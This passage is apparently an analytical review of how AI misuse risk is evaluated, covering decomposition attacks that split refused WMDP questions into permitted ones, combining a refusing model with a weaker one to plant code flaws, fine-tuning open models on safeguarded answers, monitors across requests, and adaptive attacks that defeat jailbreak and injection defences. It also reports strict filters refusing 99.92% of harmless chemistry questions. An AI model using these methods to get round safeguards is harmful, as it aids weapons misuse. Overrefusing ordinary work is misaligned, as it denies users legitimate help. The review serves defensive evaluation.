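Glukhov and colleagues tested this on WMDP questions. The protected model was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. One filter checked its inputs and outputs for unsafe content, and another checked its inputs for jailbreaks. The researchers kept only the questions that the content filter flagged as unsafe, 35 on biology and 64 on chemistry, so the adversary could not ask them directly.

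The adversaries were models much smaller than the protected one. In a decomposition attack, the adversary broke the forbidden question into smaller ones, put those to the protected model and used the replies to choose among the four options. It asked three questions in each of two rounds. For comparison, the same small models used PAIR, a jailbreaking method in which the attacking model keeps rewriting its prompt to get a direct answer.

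| Attack | Adversary's model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Filter flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral-7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Decomposition | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

For scale, a rise from 25% to 81% on one question leaks 0.95 nats, and a rise from 25% to 38% leaks 0.16. The averages can't be converted exactly to nats, because a question can leak much more if the small model starts out confidently wrong.

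Decomposition extracted more information than PAIR in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral-7B on chemistry could easily be due to chance. It also set off the filters less often. When Llama-3.1-8B attacked with biology questions, the filters raised about one flag per 33 attacks, so a company that closes accounts after repeated flags would rarely have noticed the attacks.

The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the protected model. Glukhov and colleagues report no control in which the small model answered its own smaller questions, and neither small model had a search engine. WMDP is also an odd test of refusal, because two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of its questions when asked directly (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*).

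### Capping the leakage

A guarantee against inferential adversaries has to limit how much they can learn in total. A safeguard meets Glukhov and colleagues' standard of information censorship if, for a given forbidden question,

expected leakage ≤ ε, for every prior in a stated collection and every set of k questions

Expected leakage is an average over the replies the safeguard might return. Whether the safeguard meets a cap on this average depends on who is in the stated collection. If the collection contained only strangers, the shop's receipt would satisfy a cap of 0.05 nats while revealing the whole code to the onlooker.

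To show that the standard is achievable, they adapt randomised response, the coin-flip survey method. The safeguard returns the model's real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise, where

t = ε ÷ (largest expected leakage from any one question)

Suppose the most revealing question would take some adversary in the collection from 0.1 to 0.9, a leakage of 1.98 nats, and the developer sets ε to 0.2. Then t is about 0.1, so the model answers one question in ten. To keep total leakage under the same limit for someone who asks ten questions, the model could answer only about one question in a hundred.

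The cap limits only the average leakage. Whenever the model answers, the adversary learns the full 1.98 nats, so the guarantee allows a 10% chance of a serious leak. The developer must also know the largest leakage that any question could cause, and the number of possible questions is practically unlimited.

### What the cap costs honest users

Honest users receive blanks at the same rate as attackers. If a blank is worthless to them, the model keeps only a share t of its usefulness, which is 10% in this example. The developer could apply the safeguard only to sensitive subjects, but would then have to recognise every question that might help an attacker, and decomposition attacks succeed because this is difficult.

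A cleverer safeguard might waste fewer answers, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that none can avoid the cost completely. For any safeguard that meets their standard, the information an honest user gains about their own question is at most the sum of three terms:

- ε
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the forbidden one
- the information that the reply gives the adversary in favour of harmless answers to the forbidden question

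For a historian asking about Roman trade, the second term is large, because knowing how to make a weapon would not help answer the question, so the cap hardly matters. But a vaccine researcher may need the same fact an attacker needs. The second term is then zero, and the researcher can learn little more than ε about that fact. How often honest users are in the researcher's position depends on the subject, and the theorem does not estimate it.

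### How far the comparison with differential privacy goes

Glukhov and colleagues hope their work will change AI safety research as differential privacy changed data protection. Both approaches assume that the adversary has outside knowledge and limit what the system adds to it, and both can use randomness to do so. In both, the limits add up over repeated use, so if each question can leak at most ε, k questions can leak at most kε, plus a term for replies that depend on one another.

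Differential privacy offers more even here, because its limits also hold when someone chooses questions based on earlier answers. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem treats the questions as a fixed set, but the adversary in their experiment read the first three replies before choosing its next three questions.

The comparison between differential privacy and information censorship fails because their guarantees cover different adversaries. Differential privacy holds for every prior an adversary might have, because it compares two releases, one with a person's record and one without. Information censorship compares the adversary's beliefs before and after seeing the replies. Dalenius's goal for databases made the same kind of comparison, and Dwork proved that no useful database can meet it. A useful model is likely to have the same problem, so the developer has to decide which adversaries to leave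 out of the guarantee.

Differential privacy also limits the probability of every output, so it would not allow a system that usually returns nothing but occasionally leaks everything. Its noise does less harm in a larger database, but having more users does not help distinguish a vaccine researcher's use of a fact from an attacker's use of the same fact.

### Other models as side information

In Glukhov and colleagues' experiment, the adversary's own model asked the questions and combined the replies. An adversary's model can also do the work that the protected model refuses. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, when the most capable models refused harmful requests and open models refused less often but were much less capable.

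The adversary can use several models. At each turn it picks one, sends it a prompt and reads the output, and it wins if any output meets its goal. In one test, the goal was a program that did a given job but contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus would not write one, and Llama 2 70B usually could not. The adversary therefore asked Claude for a secure version, an ordinary request, and then asked Llama to add the flaw.

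Together the two models succeeded on 43% of 300 tasks. Claude alone never succeeded. Llama alone succeeded on 2% when it wrote the flawed program in one step and 3% when it did both steps itself. The two-step test with Llama alone is the kind of control that Glukhov and colleagues' experiment lacked, and its result suggests that splitting up the task helped little without the stronger model. Other pairs gained less. For example, Mixtral 8x7B rose from 25% alone to 31% with Claude 3 Opus.

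GPT-4 judged the programs, and Claude helped write the tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain. The adversary in this test must also be unable to do the work unaided, as Jones and colleagues point out. A skilled programmer could add the flaw to a secure program by hand, without Llama.

These models are now long out of date, but the problem remains. A developer can test a new model only alongside the other models that exist at the time. When another company later releases a better open model, the older one may become more useful to attackers without being changed. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

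Brown and colleagues repeated this kind of test with newer models and questions that those models were more likely to refuse. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be harder and more harmful. They then kept only those that Claude refused, that several capable models without such strict safeguards agreed on, and that weak models usually got wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions remained. Their measure is

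uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate with the weak model alone

The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, did about as well as random guessing. The table shows the share of questions an attacker answered correctly with help from each strong model.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
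| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Decomposition had its largest advantage over jailbreaks against GPT-5, the hardest model to jailbreak. GPT-5 almost never answered the original questions, but it answered about 48% of the smaller ones. This suggests that better refusal training can make jailbreaks much harder without hindering decomposition as much.

Fifty questions is a small sample, and the weak model scored badly partly because the researchers chose questions that weak models get wrong. They did check whether the extra steps alone explained the gain. On questions the strong model answered directly, decomposition did worse than simply asking, so the gain on refused questions probably came from the strong model's replies.

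### Training an open model on harmless answers

In all of these attacks, the adversary must return to the strong model for each new task, which gives the company that runs it repeated chances to notice. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which the adversary collects harmless answers from a safeguarded model once, fine-tunes an open model on them and from then on uses only the open model.

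The researchers, several of them from Anthropic, collected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to questions in a harmless field of chemistry and screened out anything directly useful for weapons. They fine-tuned open models that no longer refused requests, then tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. They measured how much of the gap between the open model and Claude the training had closed:

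gap closed = (fine-tuned model's score − original open model's score) ÷ (Claude's score − original open model's score)

Claude's score comes from a jailbroken version that attempts the tasks. If the open model scored 1, Claude scored 3 and the fine-tuned model scored 1.8, fine-tuning would have closed 40% of the gap between the open model and Claude.

The actual figure was 38.8% for Llama 3.3 70B and 24.7% for the smallest model tested, which had 8 billion parameters. Using the open model's own answers or chemistry textbooks instead improved the open models only slightly or made them worse. Claude's answers therefore contributed something that a similar amount of ordinary text did not. But the textbooks were at school and undergraduate level, so more specialised public sources might have helped more.

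The subject of the answers also mattered. In a separate comparison, answers from the most closely related harmless field closed 33.7% of the gap, while answers from more distant sciences closed 7% to 17%. The answers had a similar style and length in every field, so the open model was not just learning to sound like Claude.

These percentages come from comparing written instructions. They don't measure the probability that someone could make a weapon, since one wrong detail can make a whole procedure useless. An earlier scoring method, which counted technical keywords, caught only 10.5% of the mistakes that the researchers deliberately introduced. Its replacement, in which a language model compares each part of a procedure with reference answers, caught 50.9%. The new method agreed with human experts on 88% of the pairs of answers they compared, while always choosing the longer answer would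 have agreed on 72%.

Refusal reduced the damage. When the researchers trained the open model on harmful answers instead, it closed 50.9% of the gap, so limiting the attacker to harmless ones cut the gain by about a third. But the newer Claude 4 Opus gave better harmless answers, and training on those closed 71.1% of the same gap, more than the older model's harmful answers did.

Strict filters made Claude nearly useless for ordinary chemistry questions but did not stop the attack. The filtered version refused 99.92% of the harmless questions that the researchers had first planned to use. They switched to other harmless questions that it would answer, and the trained model did about as well as one trained without the filters.

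### Judging requests together

A company can look for patterns across a user's requests as well as check each one. Brown and colleagues describe a group of fraudsters who used a language model to get remote jobs under false identities. The group asked for cover letters and help with interview questions, as honest applicants do, so only the whole series of requests could reveal the fraud.

Brown and colleagues compared the two approaches on their decomposition attacks. Their monitor gives each request a suspicion score and keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests, however old they are. A language model then reads these together and decides whether the user is harmful. The researchers measured how well each detector ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

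| Detector | Each request alone | A user's requests together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, with extra training on these attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model made much better use of the extra context. But attackers who mixed in many harmless requests still caused a sharp rise in false alarms.

Even a good monitor produces many false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a monitor catches 80% of attackers while wrongly flagging 5% of honest users. Among a million users, it would flag 80 attackers and about 50,000 honest people. A company could not reasonably close all those accounts, so someone would have to review the flags.

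The monitor also has to link requests from the same person, but an attacker may have several accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that a company cannot tell from requests alone who is pooling the answers, so it needs other evidence, such as reliable proof of identity.

AI companies have begun to monitor in this way, which somewhat reduces privacy. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept business customers' prompts to its most capable models, and the outputs, for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. Some businesses had used its models under an agreement that nothing would be stored, and many in regulated industries found the new rule difficult.

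Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff. This could help a bank discover a stolen password or a dishonest employee. It would be less effective if the customer were the attacker, although Anthropic's filters on individual requests would still apply.

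OpenAI is trying to avoid storing the text. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related interactions. The system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Neither company can see what an attacker does with a model from somewhere else, such as an open model on the attacker's own computer.

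### Vetted access

The theorem about honest users assumes that the same safeguard applies to everyone. A company that knows who is asking can answer the vaccine researcher and refuse others. Anthropic does this with two versions of one model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI has a similar programme for selected life-science institutions. Before granting access, it considers their biosafety and security controls and what they plan to do.

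Vetting reduces the burden on honest users but doesn't remove it, because those who haven't been vetted still have the restricted version. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected its filters to block many legitimate biology questions and pass them to a less capable model. It accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the number of blocks by about 85%, though it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change helps ordinary biologists, but the newly permitted answers are also available to anyone who wants to combine them.

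The remaining loss of performance seems small for science in general. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes to Fable's safeguards. For cybersecurity and protein design, where those safeguards are more likely to intervene, Anthropic lists scores for Mythos but not for Fable.

A vetted user can still share answers with others, and a thief can use a vetted organisation's account. Anthropic says some recent attempts at misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. It therefore monitors Mythos as well as vetting its users.

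Vetting also doesn't stop an attack that uses only answers open to everyone. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that companies could vet users before giving them access to some scientific capabilities, but they don't consider it a complete solution. To stop the attack they tested, a company would have to vet people who wanted help with ordinary chemistry.

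## What do current misuse evaluations assume the adversary knows?

Before a company reserves some answers for vetted users, it has to judge how much its model could help an attacker, which depends on what that attacker already knows. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a safety framework that sets out which capabilities call for extra safeguards and describes the attackers the company has in mind.

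### The adversaries in three safety frameworks

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, quotes the definition of a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which excludes complete beginners. It also points out that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 100,000 people have such a background, the threshold could mean enabling ten of them or all 100,000.

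Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)", so a physics graduate who has never studied biology would seem to count. CB-2 concerns new weapons and a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". This team may already have money, equipment and competent scientists, and need the model only in place of that specialist.

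A model can fall short of such a threshold and still greatly help the adversary the threshold describes. Anthropic judged that the earlier Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The definitions also change. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new weapons in May, and had added one for help to "moderately resourced state programs" in March 2025.

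Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the adversary by resources instead of education. A model reaches its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. An unemployed virologist and a first-year history student could both be low-resourced actors. The definition refers to "reference scenarios", which might specify more about what these actors know, but the framework doesn't describe them. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the company develops its scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement, and its estimates of harm are highly uncertain. In July 2026 a Google DeepMind vice president told Axios that the company had not yet reached a critical level (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026), but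 outsiders can't tell how much knowledge the adversary was assumed to have in that judgement.

| Threshold | Adversary's knowledge | Adversary's resources | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Basic relevant technical background | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team without a world-leading specialist | Well resourced | Recruiting the specialist |
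| Google, uplift level 1 | Not stated | Low to medium | No generative AI |

None of these definitions gives a time limit, although a science graduate with two years can learn much more than one with two weeks. They also don't specify whether the adversary has a laboratory or a second AI model. Google acknowledges part of the problem in its framework, warning that outsiders may try much harder to draw dangerous capabilities out of a model than the company does when assessing it.

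Misuse evaluations consider experts less often than novices. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions both people with minimal expertise and "highly skilled actors", but its High threshold covers only the novices. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes both lower barriers to entry, which help beginners, and higher-impact attacks, which could come from people who are already skilled.

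### Marginal risk and its baseline

The last column of the table matters because a threshold for "help" needs something to compare the model with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that evaluators should measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with search engines and other existing technology:

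marginal risk = risk with the model − risk from what is already available

In this approach, evaluators first work out the existing risk and defences, and only then look for evidence of what the model adds. They also write down their assumptions. The second term in the formula is the adversary's side information, so the choice of baseline can change the result a great deal.

OpenAI's High threshold compares a model with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared. Google's threshold also uses a baseline without generative AI. But when Google decides whether it can release a model that has reached the threshold, it also considers other companies' models. If those are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the marginal risk of releasing one more to be probably low. A model can therefore be dangerous compared with a world without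 generative AI but still acceptable to release because similar models are already available.

Both comparisons are legitimate, but the second has the same weakness as Moonshot's argument for releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, since small increases can add up. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, and each of ten successive models multiplies that chance by 1.2. No release adds much more than one percentage point, but after all ten the chance is 1.2¹⁰ × 1%, or about 6.2%.

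Developers count all the side information an attacker could find elsewhere when they argue that a model adds little, but they often leave it out when they argue that a model is safe because it lacks some dangerous knowledge. In an invented example of this conflict, an attacker must find certain facts and interpret them correctly. Nine in ten attackers can find the facts in a library. One in ten can interpret them alone, and six in ten can with a model's help.

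| Help from the model | Attackers who succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Facts only | 10% |
| Interpretation only | 54% |
| Both | 60% |

Because the adversary can find the facts in the library, a model that only recites them raises the success rate by just one percentage point. For the same reason, removing the facts from a model that also interprets them lowers the success rate only from 60% to 54%. A developer who forgot the library would expect it to fall to zero.

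*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two early studies that compared AI with the internet. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild gain in accuracy from GPT-4, which was not statistically significant. RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. These results supported the view that the internet already provided most of the help.

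Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers then fine-tuned it on data from 110 such viruses, after which it had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. The filtering had therefore protected against misuse only by people who lacked those data.

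### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could outperform 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was still unclear whether such a model could help a novice do laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do, as METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) explains. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial.

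The study had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each group had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

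The researchers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and the goal of each task, but no instructions. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could read forums and watch videos, but not ask anyone for help. A real attacker might instead have a knowledgeable friend but no laboratory.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

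The interval is so wide because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models were no help.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, they pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

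Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and participants may not have known enough to notice.

Even a large effect in the laboratory might not raise the overall danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 models are also long out of date, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

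### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference in a study of biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and problems related to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. In the control condition, they again had the internet but no AI.

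Ten of the participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months and alternated between the two conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each of the other 47, who could program, to one condition for a longer task. The study was therefore only partly a randomised trial, and its results on written questions come from ten people.

Novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On a virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts with internet access scored 22.2%. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The study doesn't show how much experts would have gained from AI, because none of them used it.

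AI gave no advantage on one task, a long virology problem on which the internet group averaged 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. For this task, Zhang and colleagues had given all the novices the scientific paper that describes the method. They think this explains the result, because participants only had to interpret the paper, not find it. If so, much of the models' value on such a task may come from finding the right source, and an attacker who already has it would gain less.

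This result comes from only one task. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help. The result also seems to conflict with the idea that models help people interpret difficult papers, since that help would matter most to someone who already has the papers.

The models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them. On the molecular biology test, the AI-only score was 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with AI. An attacker who knew when to trust the model could have done better than these participants without learning any more biology, so knowing how to use a model is another kind of side information.

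### How much does expertise matter?

Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself would mainly work faster. This is plausible, but the trials have barely tested it.

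Hong and colleagues checked whether prior experience in biology changed the effect of AI in their laboratory, and found no significant evidence that it did (P = 0.27). They could check this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. They had also excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, so they were comparing novices who differed only slightly in experience.

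An exercise in Anthropic's September system card compared people with a wider range of relevant knowledge. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

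Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of specialist knowledge. Five teams are too few to measure the remaining gap between generalists and specialists, and every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the gap would have been without it. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, which suggests that it contributed a lot. If the model helps generalists as much with attacks, a definition that counts only world-leading specialists as experts would miss many capable people.

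*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the laboratory trial, argues that help for novices is the wrong thing to measure because help for experts matters more and comes first. Ratios like those in the trials can obscure this. Suppose AI doubles a novice's chance of success from 0.5% to 1% and raises an expert's from 40% to 60%. The novice's relative gain is larger, but the expert gains 20 percentage points and the novice only half a point.

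The argument also depends on how many people in each group would try. With those figures, 10,000 novices would produce 50 additional successes and 100 experts would produce 20. Nobody knows the real numbers, so a trial of novices can't replace a trial of experts, or the reverse.

### What red-teamers know and what they receive

To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic recruited red-teamers, who play the attacker to find a system's weaknesses. They included specialists in virology, biosecurity and defence against chemical and biological weapons, as well as non-experts. They generally used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without training it to refuse, and they had web search and research tools. The system card gives the length of the crop exercise but not of the sessions with weapons experts.

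The experts rated the model's help from 0 (no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but another gave it 0.

Three chemists are too few to tell whether they disagreed because of what they already knew, what they asked or how they used the scale. The scale usefully includes a baseline, but experts have to judge the value of information they may already know. An expert could easily underestimate how much the same answer would help a science graduate.

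Anthropic also asked some of its own STEM Fellows to design a dangerous agent with the model. The model contributed substantially to the designs, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of significant gaps. The fellows found that they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. Across the sessions, the model made some large errors, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch them, and others carried them into their plans.

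MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, finds that Anthropic's decision on CB-2 rests mostly on the model's failure to give these red-teamers good strategic judgement, expert ideas and reliable technical guidance. Errors that a specialist would catch are less of a barrier to a team that employs one. CB-2 concerns teams that lack the very best specialists, but its definition doesn't specify how good their other scientists are, and the result depends on that.

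Anthropic had also run two biology trials for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that people who used the model in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The difference is the marginal benefit over another AI model. The trial also had a control group, which scored 0.27 on average. The highest average score was 0.68, for an agentic version of Mythos Preview.

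### Defeating the safeguard and doing the task

Most of these tests skip the step of getting past a model's safeguards, which a real attacker has to do. Anthropic's red-teamers generally had a model without safeguards, and Hong and colleagues used models without safety filters. These tests measured what people could do once the safeguards were bypassed, which is a sensible worst case, but not who could bypass them.

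Getting past a safeguard requires different knowledge from using the answer. A skilled jailbreaker may be unable to tell whether the resulting instructions would work, while a virologist who would see the mistakes might not know how to get the question past a filter. An evaluation that describes its testers only as "experts" or "novices" therefore needs to specify whether the label refers to jailbreaking or to the subject matter.

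The computer-based study shows how easily the two can be confused. The safeguards were active, but 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. They were novices in biology, but some had experience testing language models and writing prompts. The figure may also be high because some of the questions were too harmless to trigger a refusal.

An estimate of misuse risk has to combine an attacker's knowledge of jailbreaking with their knowledge of biology. If one would-be attacker in a hundred can defeat the safeguards, one in a hundred can do the biology, and the two skills are unrelated, only one in 10,000 can do both. But if someone posts a working jailbreak online, it becomes side information available to every attacker, and the share who can do both rises to one in a hundred. Two people who each have one of the skills can also work together.

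In its 2025 *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to begin by stating which harms their safeguards should prevent, and which attackers and attack methods those safeguards should withstand. This makes the third part of the guarantee explicit, though developers still choose the attacker.

OpenAI's framework also uses threat models that take its safeguards into account. Google's framework gives the example that a model's refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks may together imply that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards. That would be good evidence about an attacker who has to force a forbidden answer, but not about an inferential adversary, who can work from permitted answers.

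## How should an evaluation model the adversary's prior knowledge?

Even after stating who the attacker is, an evaluator has to decide how much that attacker knows. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, points out that a full description of an attack must state the adversary's resources, which include information from outside the protected data. An evaluator can assume that the adversary knows as much as possible, model the people most likely to attack, or test adversaries with different amounts of knowledge.

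### Assuming the worst

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now use the name Kerckhoffs's principle for the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but it can't easily replace a cipher that thousands of people use.

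The same rule applies to AI safeguards, and developers who ignored it have often overestimated their defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against instructions planted in text that an AI agent reads. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that had stopped all but about 1% of a fixed set of attacks failed more than 95% of the time against the adapted attacks. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues combined with data filtering, failed on every request in a standard jailbreaking test.

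These attackers also had more computing power and more attempts than earlier tests allowed, so knowledge of the defence doesn't explain the whole difference. The results for a defence called MELON show the effect of knowledge more clearly. MELON looks for planted instructions by running the model a second time on a substitute task, and it relies partly on the attacker not knowing about that task. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker had full details of it.

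An attacker who knows how a defence works can always ignore that information, so having it can't weaken the attack. A defence that stops a fully informed attacker will therefore stop less informed ones, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess how much an attacker knows. In data privacy, *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* (2014) describes the benefit of worst-case assumptions as not "losing sleep wondering exactly what the adversary knows".

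The main drawback of a worst-case test is that it can reject protection that works. *Attaxonomy* (2024) considers the standard adversary in differential privacy "far too strong" to help people choose privacy settings in many real cases. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) note in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* that the formal guarantee is almost meaningless when ε is between 100 and a billion, yet models trained with such values have withstood the best attempts to reconstruct their training data. A better attack might still reconstruct it.

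Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key, also has no obvious counterpart for knowledge of the subject. Someone who already knows everything about building a weapon gains nothing from a model's help, so the best-informed adversary can't be the worst case when evaluators are measuring uplift.

### Modelling the likeliest attackers

Draft guidance from NIST describes misuse risk as depending partly on attackers' motives, resources and constraints. An evaluator who takes this approach tries to describe the people who might really attack.

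Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) model the adversary in unusual detail in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The red-teamers playing the novice must have at least the same resources, including other AI models, money to buy jailbreaks and whatever a novice could find out about the safeguards. The developer hires people who are good at jailbreaking and pays them for success.

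The developer measures how long the red-teamers take to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, then adds that time to the novice's project. Suppose a novice with an unrestricted model has a 5% chance of success after making 100 requests over ten days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice reaches the same 5% only after 50 days, and many would have given up by then. If the developer also estimates how long novices persist, how many try each year and how much damage a success would do, it can convert the red-teamers' time into a level of risk and compare that with a threshold.

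This approach avoids blocking a model because of attackers who don't exist, but it works only if the evaluator chooses the right attacker. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) observe in *That which we call private* that people often strengthen their guarantees by assuming weaker attackers. A test built around a lone novice may miss the other attackers Chan and colleagues describe. Organised groups can pool their skills, and insiders can get round checks on users. A state may gain relatively little, but even a modest improvement could matter more because it already has specialists and laboratories.

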